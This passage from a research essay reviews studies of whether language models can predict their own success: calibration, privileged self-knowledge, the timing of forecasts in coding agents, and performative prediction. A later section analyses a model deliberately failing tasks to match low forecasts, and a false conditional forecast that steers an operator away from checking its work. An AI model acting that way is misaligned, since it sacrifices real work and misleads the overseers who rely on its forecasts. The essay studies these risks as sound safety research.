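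Calibration improved far more than any of this. Expected calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, largely because the average forecast dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement comes just from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

The forecasts were still useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the success rate was between 56% and 66%, compared with 49% overall. An operator deciding which tasks to hand over doesn't need the agent to foresee which attempts will fail.

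On TextWorld, Hathidara reports that some ability to tell good attempts from bad ones emerged, because within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 on the tasks that both agents shared. This rise is hard to accept as foresight, because across all usable tasks the AUROC was 0.476 before training, 0.506 after it, and 0.517 for a control agent rewarded only for stating forecasts in the right format. All three are close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

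### Can a model predict itself better than other models can?

Hathidara didn't compare the agent's forecasts with another forecaster's, so his results can't show whether the agent knew anything about itself that an outsider couldn't know. Researchers call such knowledge privileged access and disagree about whether language models have it.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained both models on records of the first model's behaviour, then asked both what the first would do in hypothetical situations. The first model predicted itself better. Because both had learned from the same records, the researchers attributed the difference to introspection. However, the advantage was mostly limited to simple settings and didn't consistently extend to tasks unlike the training data.

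Later work with similar designs has had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour in counterfactual experiments. Both models became much better at predicting themselves, but the other model predicted each one's behaviour just as well. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped a third model predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate reasoning trace.

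These studies are about predicting what a model will do or say. Predicting whether its answer will be correct is different, because correctness depends on the question as well as the model. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 69.35% of the time and Qwen's 69.0%. They were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness.

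This is evidence against a large advantage, but the test wasn't very sensitive. Llama answers about 66% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be right about 66% of the time. Both trained models beat that by only about three points, which leaves little room for a difference between them. With about 3,500 test questions, each trained model's accuracy also has a standard error of 0.8 points.

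Xiao and colleagues also trained one predictor on the records of eight models. When it wasn't shown the answers, this predictor was two points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's record. This fits the idea that the same questions are hard for different models, but the combined predictor also had eight times as many training examples, which could explain the gain.

Shared difficulty could make real self-knowledge harder to detect, as well as create a false appearance of it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. With that much agreement, a signal of one model's success is also a good predictor of the other's.

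The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's internal state after it had read a question, rather than asking the model for a forecast. The classifiers predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly. Across all questions, those that used the model's own state had no consistent advantage over those that used another model's. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own state now gave slightly better predictions. In an analysis with four models, the advantage was at most 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the network's layers. On mathematics questions there was no advantage.

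The contrast is plausible, because whether a model remembers a fact depends on its particular training, while a hard calculation is hard for most models. But Ashuach and colleagues chose these questions by their outcomes, which makes the size of the advantage difficult to interpret. On questions where the two models' results are opposite, any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that this one will fail. The other model's internal state therefore predicts this model's results less well than it would on ordinary questions. A model's internal state may also contain information that never reaches its stated forecasts.

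*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* offers somewhat stronger evidence of self-knowledge. In its main experiment, models chose between answering a question themselves and passing it to a teammate. The researchers regressed this choice on whether the model had answered the same question correctly before, along with cues to difficulty such as the question's length. On all four sets of questions, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and several others were significantly more likely to keep questions they could answer. But the correlation between choice and correctness, before adjusting for those cues, was never above 0.32. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have controlled for every cue. Other models' success on the same questions would have been a stronger control.

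Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closest to running the rival regression. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations. Most of these measured behaviour such as giving in to pushback from a user, but one measured success on questions from different subjects. The models predicted their own rates, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with the true rates, controlling for the average of the other models. Testing whether this partial correlation is 0 is equivalent to testing beta = 0.

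Across all nine evaluations, the partial correlation was 0.04 when a model saw only a description of the situation, which is indistinguishable from 0. When the model saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), which is small but distinguishable from 0. It came mainly from the evaluations of discrimination and of giving in to pushback, not from the one that measured success. Blandfort and Pawar also warn that a positive value doesn't prove self-knowledge, since a model may notice something general about the questions that the average of the other models misses.

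For success on exam questions, the correlations before any adjustment were:

| Predictor of a model's success rate by subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself | 0.43 |
| The model's forecast for "capable AI agents in general" | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' forecasts for themselves | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' actual success rates | 0.83 |

Part of the difference between 0.43 and 0.62 must come from averaging, which removes noise. Asking about AI agents in general worked almost as well as asking the model about itself, so little of the information in the forecast was specific to that model. Naming the model did raise its forecasts of success, which would affect the mean gap between forecasts and outcomes even if the slope stayed the same.

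Blandfort and Pawar also estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in success between subjects was specific to a model, compared with up to 97% for some kinds of behaviour. On this evaluation, forecasting from the other models' average would therefore have been almost as accurate as perfect self-forecasting. Models may differ more on single tasks than on whole subjects, so a fair test of self-knowledge needs tasks that some models solve and others don't. An operator who only wants accurate forecasts may do better to look up how other models did on the same tasks than to ask the model.

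## Forecasts made with or after the answer

Success depends on the attempt as well as the task. An agent may choose a bad approach to an easy task, for example, and a forecast can account for that only if the model makes it after the attempt has begun. The timing of a forecast therefore affects both what regression slope to expect and how to interpret it.

### What a forecast can know about an attempt

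An attempt's chance of success is T + s, where T is the model's average chance on that task and s is how much the approach taken in this attempt raises or lowers it. Over many attempts s averages 0, and it is unrelated to T. Suppose that T has a variance of 0.04 across tasks, s has a variance of 0.02, and the model solves half of its attempts.

A perfect forecast is T + s if it is based on the attempt, and T if it is based only on the task. The slope is 1 in both cases.

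But a model may forecast by working through the task in a separate conversation and judging that imagined attempt. Its forecast is then T + s′, where s′ has the same variance as s but belongs to a different approach. The forecast and the outcome have only T in common, so

beta = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(s)) = 0.04 / 0.06 = 2/3

| What the forecast reflects | Slope | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
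|---|---|---|---|---|
| This attempt (T + s) | 1 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.190 |
| The task only (T) | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Another attempt (T + s′) | 2/3 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.230 |

The imagined approach acts like noise in the forecast, and averaging over several imagined attempts reduces this noise. With five attempts, the slope rises to 0.91. In the earlier example with good and bad plans, the tasks did not differ, so Var(T) and the slope were both 0.

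The first two rows have the same slope and differ only in discrimination, so a slope of 1 for forecasts made after the answer doesn't show that the model learned anything from the answer.

A retrospective forecast also has to be compared with the outcome of the same attempt. If a researcher instead compares perfect forecasts of T + s with the success rate over many other attempts at the same tasks, the slope is again 2/3. A prospective forecast can be compared with either the outcome of one attempt or the success rate over many, but the success rate is less noisy.

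*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to training. Its reasoning models state one forecast before thinking and another after answering. Training rewards the first for being close to the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are right, and the second for being close to 1 if the model's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a set of mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an expected calibration error 52.5% lower than with the best single-forecast method.

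The pairing matters more for the second forecast than for the first. T would still be the best first forecast if the reward were for matching a single outcome, though the signal would be noisier. But rewarding the second forecast for matching the group's success rate would teach the model to leave out s, the only advantage of waiting for the answer.

### When a mistake supports itself

A model that sees its own attempt may misjudge it, because the false belief that led to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right.

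Suppose a model reviews 200 of its attempts. It sees a problem in 100 of them and forecasts 0.3 for each, and 30 succeed. It sees no problem in the other 100 and forecasts 0.9 for each. If these forecasts were calibrated, 90 of the attempts would succeed and the slope would be 1. Instead, 40 fail because they rely on a false belief about what a library function returns, and 54 of the remaining 60 succeed. The success rate at a forecast of 0.9 is therefore 54%, so the slope is (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.4 and the mean gap is 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18.

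If the 40 misconceptions had been spread evenly over both groups, the slope would have been 0.8. The slope dropped further because the misconceptions were concentrated where the model was most confident.

Misconceptions have the opposite effect here from when a model grades itself, because an independent test determines the outcome and only the forecast is wrong.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly may not expose a misconception, because counting agreement can't distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), eight open-weight models answered each problem eight times. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers matched one another more often with reasoning on than with it off. These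 comparisons involve only two related models, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent results.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found something similar within a single attempt by measuring the probability that a small vision-language model gave, at each point in its reasoning, to the answer it would eventually choose. That probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. These are internal probabilities, not stated forecasts, but they suggest that growing confidence during reasoning can be poor evidence of success.

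### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues compared all three timings on the same attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change an average of about 107 lines across four files. A separate agent running on the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed. When forecasting after the attempt, this agent could read the finished patch and the project's files but could not run tests.

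The table gives the average forecast, with AUROC in brackets.

| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
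| After, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Forecasts made before and after the attempt were both far too high on average. In all three models, AUROC was slightly lower after the attempt than before it, even though the later forecaster had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the forecaster from the difficulty of the task. On one repair to a web browser, the early forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was getting a technical setting exactly right without a reference. After reading the patch, the agent forecast 82%, but the patch failed.

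The evidence for a general decline is weak. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. If timing made no difference, three models would all move in the same direction a quarter of the time, and more often if the shared tasks make their results similar. The data do make it unlikely that reading the patch helped a lot.

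We can learn a little about the slopes from the published Brier scores. As with the terminal tasks, subtracting the uncertainty and the squared mean gap from the Brier score leaves (1 − 2 beta) Var(F), which is positive when the slope, beta, is below one half.

| Model | Forecast | Brier score | Uncertainty | (Mean gap)² | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 0.33 | 0.228 | 0.123 | −0.020 |
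| GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 0.40 | 0.228 | 0.152 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 0.34 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.006 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 0.36 | 0.197 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 0.77 | 0.172 | 0.593 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After | 0.65 | 0.172 | 0.303 | 0.176 |

Rounding can move each remainder by about 0.01. Even allowing for that, GPT's fitted slope was above 0.5 before the attempt and below 0.5 after it, and Claude's was below 0.5 after it. Gemini's remainder of 0.176 is close to the largest variance that forecasts averaging 77% can have, so nearly all its forecasts were close to 0 or 100% and its slope was at most about 0.04. The standard errors of these slopes are large with 100 tasks, but the slopes fit the misconception example better than they fit the ideal forecaster who sees T + s.

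### Doubt that carries no information

During the attempt, forecasts fell in 71% of GPT's cases and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this drop "cold feet". It did not help identify failures, because average forecasts for attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts fell more on successes (by 46 points) than on failures (by 38).

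Claude's average forecast fell from 37% at the halfway point to 17% at three quarters, while its success rate was 27%. If the decline was steady, the average forecast matched the success rate about five eighths of the way through. Forecasts collected only at that point would have been unbiased on average, but their AUROC would have been about 0.52, barely better than chance.

### Asking the model to look for bugs

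When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the patch was correct, average forecasts fell by 12 to 15 points. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed added a single field to a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that another function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

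Because all the forecasts were too high, a prompt that merely lowered them would also reduce the error. To test whether the prompt did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the forecasts fell for patches that worked with how much they fell for patches that failed.

| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
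| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT's forecasts for good and bad patches alike. It may have helped the other two models tell good patches from bad ones, but neither difference is significant. The bug-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Simple recalibration worked better than the bug-finding prompt on GPT's forecasts. Platt scaling, the correction from Cox's regression, reduced the expected calibration error of the ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

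That error of 0.01 almost certainly makes the correction look better than it is, since the paper doesn't mention testing it on a separate set of tasks. On 100 new tasks, even a forecaster who always stated GPT's true success rate would typically show an error of about 0.04 by chance. The comparison still supports the point that, for GPT, anyone with past results could have got the benefit of the bug-finding prompt without running it.

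Models' favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT's average forecast was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT solved more tasks than Gemini, so some of each difference is justified. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests for favouritism more cleanly by presenting the same multiple-choice answer either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, so only the apparent author changes.

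### Where seeing the answer does help

In question answering, by contrast, forecasts made after the answer were usually better than those made before it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 questions per domain. In nearly all settings, the later forecasts were better calibrated and better at predicting correctness. The gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics.

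This may not contradict the coding results. Working through a mathematics problem can show that a step fails or that the result makes no sense, so a good deal of s becomes visible. A software patch can look tidy and still break something in a file the reviewer never opened, and the reviewing agents could not run the code to check. Whether a later forecast is better seems to depend on how much the forecaster can learn about the quality of the work from the work itself, which can differ a lot between tasks.

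### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asks whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The first stage didn't mention this choice.

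Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each set of ratings, one for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer and one for predicting whether the answer was right. For four models without reasoning, tested on two question sets, the ratings given in words predicted the model's choice better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations, by 0.05 to 0.26. The same was true of four reasoning models in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16. The probability that models without reasoning assigned to the answer itself predicted both about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than the ratings did.

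Even a perfectly calibrated model can show this kind of difference. Suppose a model forecasts 0.6 for 100 answers and 0.9 for another 100, is right at those rates, and stands by an answer only when its forecast is 0.9. Its forecasts predict whether it stands by an answer with an AUROC of 1, but they predict whether the answer is correct with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers with a 0.9 forecast are wrong.

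Kumaran recognises this problem and tests for it further by removing from the ratings everything they shared with the answer's own probability. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

So part of a model's stated confidence correlates with whether it stands by its answer, but not with whether the answer is right. Kumaran interprets this part as readiness to commit. But a lasting misconception would produce the same pattern, because a model that wrongly believes its answer will rate it highly and later stand by it. Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would predict neither outcome. That doesn't follow if the model bases its choice on the same noisy estimate, since the noise then affects the choice too.

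The two interpretations have the same consequence for the calibration test. A component of the forecast that is unrelated to correctness lowers the slope, as noise does. But this component persists from one request to the next, so averaging forecasts or using an instrumental variable won't remove it. Asking a model whether it is sure also does little to confirm a high forecast, because the reply may come from the same source.

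The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Answer probabilities were available in only seven of the 16 combinations. In four of those seven, they predicted correctness less well than the ratings did, so they are a poor proxy there for the information the model has about its answer.

### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model's confidence rating comes from. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, altering its internal state at one position in the text at a time and checking whether the rating changed.

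Changes at the position immediately after the answer altered the rating, even though that position comes before the request for a rating. Changes at the position just before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first word, had no effect. Blocking the position that outputs the rating from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. In a shortened prompt, blocking it from reading the position just after the answer changed about 21%.

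The rating therefore mostly reflects a judgement the model formed as it finished answering. That judgement contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's words, which explained only 10% of the variance in ratings, while the model's internal state after the answer explained 38%.

This helps to explain how a model can keep a misconception when asked for its confidence. If it doesn't re-examine the question, it has little chance to discover the error. However, the main experiments told the model to give its rating without reasoning first. A model that checks its work before rating it, as the bug-finding agents did, may well base its rating on something else.

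In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects what models do. They let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a "high confidence" vector to the model's internal state reduced the share of declined questions to 7.0%, and adding the opposite vector raised it to 66.5%.

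These figures are striking, but they partly follow from how the researchers constructed the vector. They used questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining, minus questions on which the preference was weak. Such a vector should make a model decline less whether or not the vector represents confidence. The researchers also derived it from answer probabilities, not stated confidence. Their evidence for stated confidence is correlational. In all four models, confidence ratings helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for answer probabilities.

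Kumaran's later study of Gemma 4 did use a vector specific to stated confidence, and the vector shifted the model's decision to stand by an answer. He attributes both the stated number and the decision to the same internal state, and doesn't claim that the number causes the decision.

Inflated ratings also don't seem to depend on one particular wording of the request. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the components inside a 3-billion-parameter model that contribute most to inflated confidence, then repeated the search with three other wordings. Six to eight of the top ten components were the same each time.

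### Solving the task before forecasting it

When someone asks a reasoning model for a forecast before it starts a task, it may solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then rate that solution.

If the attempt follows in the same conversation and the model reuses the hidden solution, the forecast reflects T + s. The slope can then be 1 and discrimination high without the model showing any foresight. If the attempt is in a separate conversation, the forecast reflects T + s′, and the slope falls to 2/3 in the example above. Either way, the forecast may take as much computation as the attempt, which defeats the purpose of asking for a forecast before delegating a task.

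No published study seems to measure how often this happens. Researchers can prevent it by setting the reasoning budget to zero, as Barkan and colleagues did, but then the forecasts come from a model in a different mode from the one people use. Finlay and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models to output the first forecast before thinking. Outside researchers usually can't do that with a commercial model.

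They can still look for signs of hidden solving. If the model uses about as many tokens before its forecast as it does in a normal attempt, it has probably already solved the task. Another sign is a within-task AUROC clearly above 0.5, which means that the model already knew something about the attempt or that the forecast affected it.

For short questions, no design can fully separate forecasting from answering. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of a question, before it had output anything. A linear readout of that state had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered correctly over 50 samples. The readout may reflect recognition that a question is hard, or an answer the model has already partly worked out. A model can work out much less of an hour-long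 software task before it starts.

### Whether asking changes the answer

A request for a forecast could change how well the model does, but for short questions the evidence is reassuring.

*Darmok* (2026) tested whether asking for confidence affects accuracy, using 463 crossword clues with one Gemini and one Claude model. Among clues that the model completed in both conditions, removing the request changed whether the answer was right on 3 of 311 clues for Gemini and 7 of 370 for Claude. Accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points lower without the request for both models. From these counts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1 percentage point for Gemini and 1.5 for Claude, so a large effect is unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions ran in different sessions and it excludes clues that timed out in either one.

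A third version of the prompt also removed the request for an explanation. Accuracy then fell by 3.9 points for Gemini and by 2.1 points for Claude, though Claude's drop was not significant. A researcher who compared a prompt that asked for neither an explanation nor a forecast with one that asked for both could easily have attributed the difference to the forecast.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated eight tasks without asking for confidence and found no change in accuracy. In models without instruction training, though, asking for confidence slightly altered the internal probabilities of the answers. The tone of the prompt had a clearer effect on the confidence ratings. Approval raised them most, but criticism and irrelevant remarks also raised them, and the ratings became less closely related to the internal probabilities.

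Asking a model to rate its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked internal signals for states such as happiness and interest in eight models during conversations. A request to rate one of these states moved its signal by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the signal after an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as much. These ratings are not forecasts of success, so the result applies only by analogy, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a rating describes the model's state before the question.

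Asking for the forecast and the answer in a single request may do more harm. When Miao and Ungar asked models only for confidence, the internal direction separating high from low confidence was weakly aligned with the direction separating high from low accuracy, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for an answer and a rating together, the similarity was negative, as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they report reading the internal states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, so the double request itself seems a likelier cause. The models were small, and opposed internal directions don't establish that the stated forecasts got worse by the same amount.

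### Designs that keep the two apart

The simplest precaution is to use separate contexts. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) first asks the model for a forecast, then presents the question again with no mention of confidence, so that the attempt is the same as it would be in ordinary use. Finally, it shows the model its own answer and asks for a second forecast.

With separate contexts, however, a slope below 1 may come from s′ rather than poor judgement of the task. Averaging forecasts from several new conversations reduces this problem.

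Some operators will want the forecast in the same conversation as the task, for instance when an agent reports its chances of success before it starts work. They need to know whether asking for the forecast affects the outcome. To find out, a researcher can run each task twice, once with the request and once without, in random order and with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and compare the success rates.

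This takes many tasks because agents' results vary between attempts anyway. Suppose a model solves half its attempts, and results on two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.6. The two results will then differ on 20% of tasks even if asking for a forecast has no effect. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect would require about 160 tasks, and the same chance of detecting a three-point effect would require about 1,700. The crossword experiment could detect small effects with a few hundred clues because results in its two conditions differed on only 1% to 2% of them. No comparable experiment seems to exist for long agentic tasks, where a forecast of 30% at the start of the conversation has far more opportunity to affect the work that follows.

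## When the model can steer the outcome towards its forecast

A language model that forecasts its own success also does the task, so it can affect whether the forecast comes true, unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change whether it rains. The model can't solve tasks beyond its ability, but it can always fail on purpose. It may even be able to match a numerical forecast exactly. For example, a model that forecasts it will use 50,000 tokens can stop early or pad its output to match that number.

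A model steers when it changes the attempt in a way that brings the outcome closer to the forecast. It doesn't have to plan or intend this, because training that rewards accurate forecasts can produce the same behaviour.

### Failing on purpose

Suppose a model can tell apart two groups of 50 tasks. It always solves the tasks in the first group and has a 50% chance of solving each task in the second. It could forecast 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and try every task. Or it could forecast 1 and 0, and deliberately answer every task in the second group wrong.

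| | Forecast 1 and 0.5, try everything | Forecast 1 and 0, fail the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 |
| R² | 1/3 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 1 |
| Expected successes | 75 | 50 |

The intercept and slope are perfect in both cases. The model that fails on purpose scores better on every other measure of the forecasts, including R² (the share of the variance in outcomes that the regression line accounts for), even though it solves 25 fewer tasks.

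Steering can create discrimination even when the tasks don't differ in difficulty. Suppose a model could solve each of 100 tasks 80% of the time. It picks 50 of them by an arbitrary feature, such as the first letter of the description, forecasts 0 for those and deliberately fails them. It forecasts 0.8 for the rest and tries to solve them. The slope is 1 and AUROC is 0.92, but the model solves 40 tasks instead of 80. An outsider who knew only how hard the tasks were couldn't have predicted which ones the model would fail, so a regression that included the outsider's forecast as a rival would seem to show strong evidence of self-knowledge.

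*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. A model with probability c of solving a task can forecast any lower probability p and still be calibrated if it makes a real attempt with probability p/c and answers with gibberish otherwise. For example, a model that could solve the task 80% of the time can forecast 20% and make a real attempt a quarter of the time.

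Failing on purpose improves a model's calibration only when its forecast is below its ability. Most models in the studies so far forecast far more success than they achieved, so deliberate failures would have made their calibration worse. Steering is a more serious worry for models whose training rewards calibration.

### When the forecast has a partial effect

A forecast could also influence the attempt without deciding it. A model that has just stated a 20% chance of success might give up at the first error, while one that has stated 90% might keep looking for a fix. A simple way to write this is

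chance of success = kF + (1 − k)p

where p is the chance of success without a forecast and k is the strength of the influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses the same formula for forecasts in general and calls the effect "drift".

Subtracting F from both sides gives an average forecast error of (1 − k)(p − F), so influence shrinks every systematic error by the factor 1 − k. If forecasts are 20 points too high and k is 0.5, the average error is −0.10 instead of −0.20. Detecting it then takes about four times as many tasks.

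Influence also hides noise. Suppose that forecasts equal p plus random noise. Without influence, the slope is L = Var(p) / Var(F), the flattening from measurement error described earlier. With influence, part of the noise comes true, and the slope becomes

beta = k + (1 − k)L

| k | Mean gap if forecasts are 20 points too high | Slope if L = 0.75 | Slope if L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.24 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
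| 0 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the tasks are all equally hard and the forecasts are pure noise, so the whole slope comes from the forecasts' influence on the outcomes. In the first row, k is negative, which would happen if high forecasts made a model work less carefully. This makes errors look larger than they would without the influence.

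A regression gives only one slope, so it can't separate k from L. A slope of 0.8 could come from fairly informative forecasts with no influence (L = 0.8, k = 0), noisier forecasts with some influence (L = 0.6, k = 0.5), or uninformative forecasts with a strong influence (L = 0, k = 0.8).

Central banks face the same problem, because they forecast inflation and also try to control it. The Bank of Korea sets an inflation target, and Seong and Lee show that its inflation forecasts converge on that target at longer horizons. They found no similar bias in its forecasts of growth or unemployment. If the bank always returned inflation to target in time, forecasting the target would be correct. The forecasts still had the systematic errors described earlier, so whatever influence the bank had wasn't enough to remove them. But the test measures only the errors that remained after the bank acted, so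 it can't show how large they would have been otherwise.

### Correct forecasts as fixed points

When a forecast affects the outcome, it is not obvious what makes the forecast correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast correct if it equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast has been made. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the function from forecasts to resulting probabilities, meaning that the function leaves it unchanged.

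Under the drift formula with k below 1, the only fixed point is F = p, where the forecast equals the chance the outcome would have had without a forecast. If k is 1, every forecast is a fixed point, so whatever probability the model forecasts becomes the true chance of the outcome.

Chan also considers "reversion", in which extreme forecasts pull the chance of success towards one half. His formula for the chance of success is 0.5s + (1 − s)p, where s = 4(F − 0.5)². If p is 0.9 and the model forecasts 0.9, the chance of success falls to 0.64. The correct forecast is about 0.78, because making that forecast gives a chance of success of about 0.78.

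Some situations have no correct forecast. Suppose a model's work succeeds 90% of the time if someone checks it and 5% of the time if nobody does, and the operator orders checks only when the model forecasts a chance of success below 50%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a 90% chance of success, and any other forecast leads to a 5% chance, so no forecast matches the chance it produces. This can happen only because the chance of success jumps when the forecast reaches 50%. If it changed continuously with the forecast, there would always be at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the chance of success it produces.

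To solve this, Boeken and colleagues propose a conditional forecast of success, such as "90% with checks, 5% without". Both numbers are correct whatever the operator does, because the forecast affects success only through the operator's decision to check.

### Why proper scoring rules can fail

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the log score, gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't change the outcome.

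The Brier score shows what goes wrong. If q is the chance of success once the model has made its forecast, the expected score is

(F − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, but a model can reduce it to 0 by making sure it fails the task.

Even partial influence distorts the forecasts. Chan proves that under drift, no strictly proper scoring rule makes p the best forecast unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. For the Brier score, his solution implies that the best forecast is (1 − k) / (1 − 2k) times as far from 0.5 as p is. If k is 0.2 and p is 0.7, the best forecast is 0.77, which raises the true chance only to 0.71. Regressing outcomes on such forecasts gives a slope of 1 − k, or 0.8, so the joint test could detect the distortion with enough tasks. If k is 0.5 or more, the best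 forecast is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly 0.5.

Chan adds audits that penalise forecasts for being far from p. Larger penalties bring the forecasts closer to p, but no finite penalty makes stating p optimal. The auditor also has to know something about p, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Learning about p may be easier with language models, because researchers can estimate it by running the task many times without a forecast.

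Conditional forecasts don't solve the scoring problem on their own. In the example with checks, suppose we compute the model's Brier score from whichever half of its forecast applies. If it truthfully forecasts 90% with checks and 5% without, the operator orders checks and the expected score is 0.09. If it instead forecasts 1% with checks and 5% without, the operator sees no point in checking, so the false half of the forecast is never tested and the expected score is 0.0475, which is better.

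Boeken and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to score only the miscalibration, leaving out the unpredictability. This requires two independent attempts at the same task under the same forecast, because (F − Y₁)(F − Y₂) equals (F − q)² on average. This score removes the reward for predictable failure but doesn't reward success, so both strategies in the 100-task example would score 0.

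The second solution adds the user's benefit from the outcome to the score. Researchers who train language models to be calibrated have arrived at much the same idea.

### Rewarding success as well as calibration

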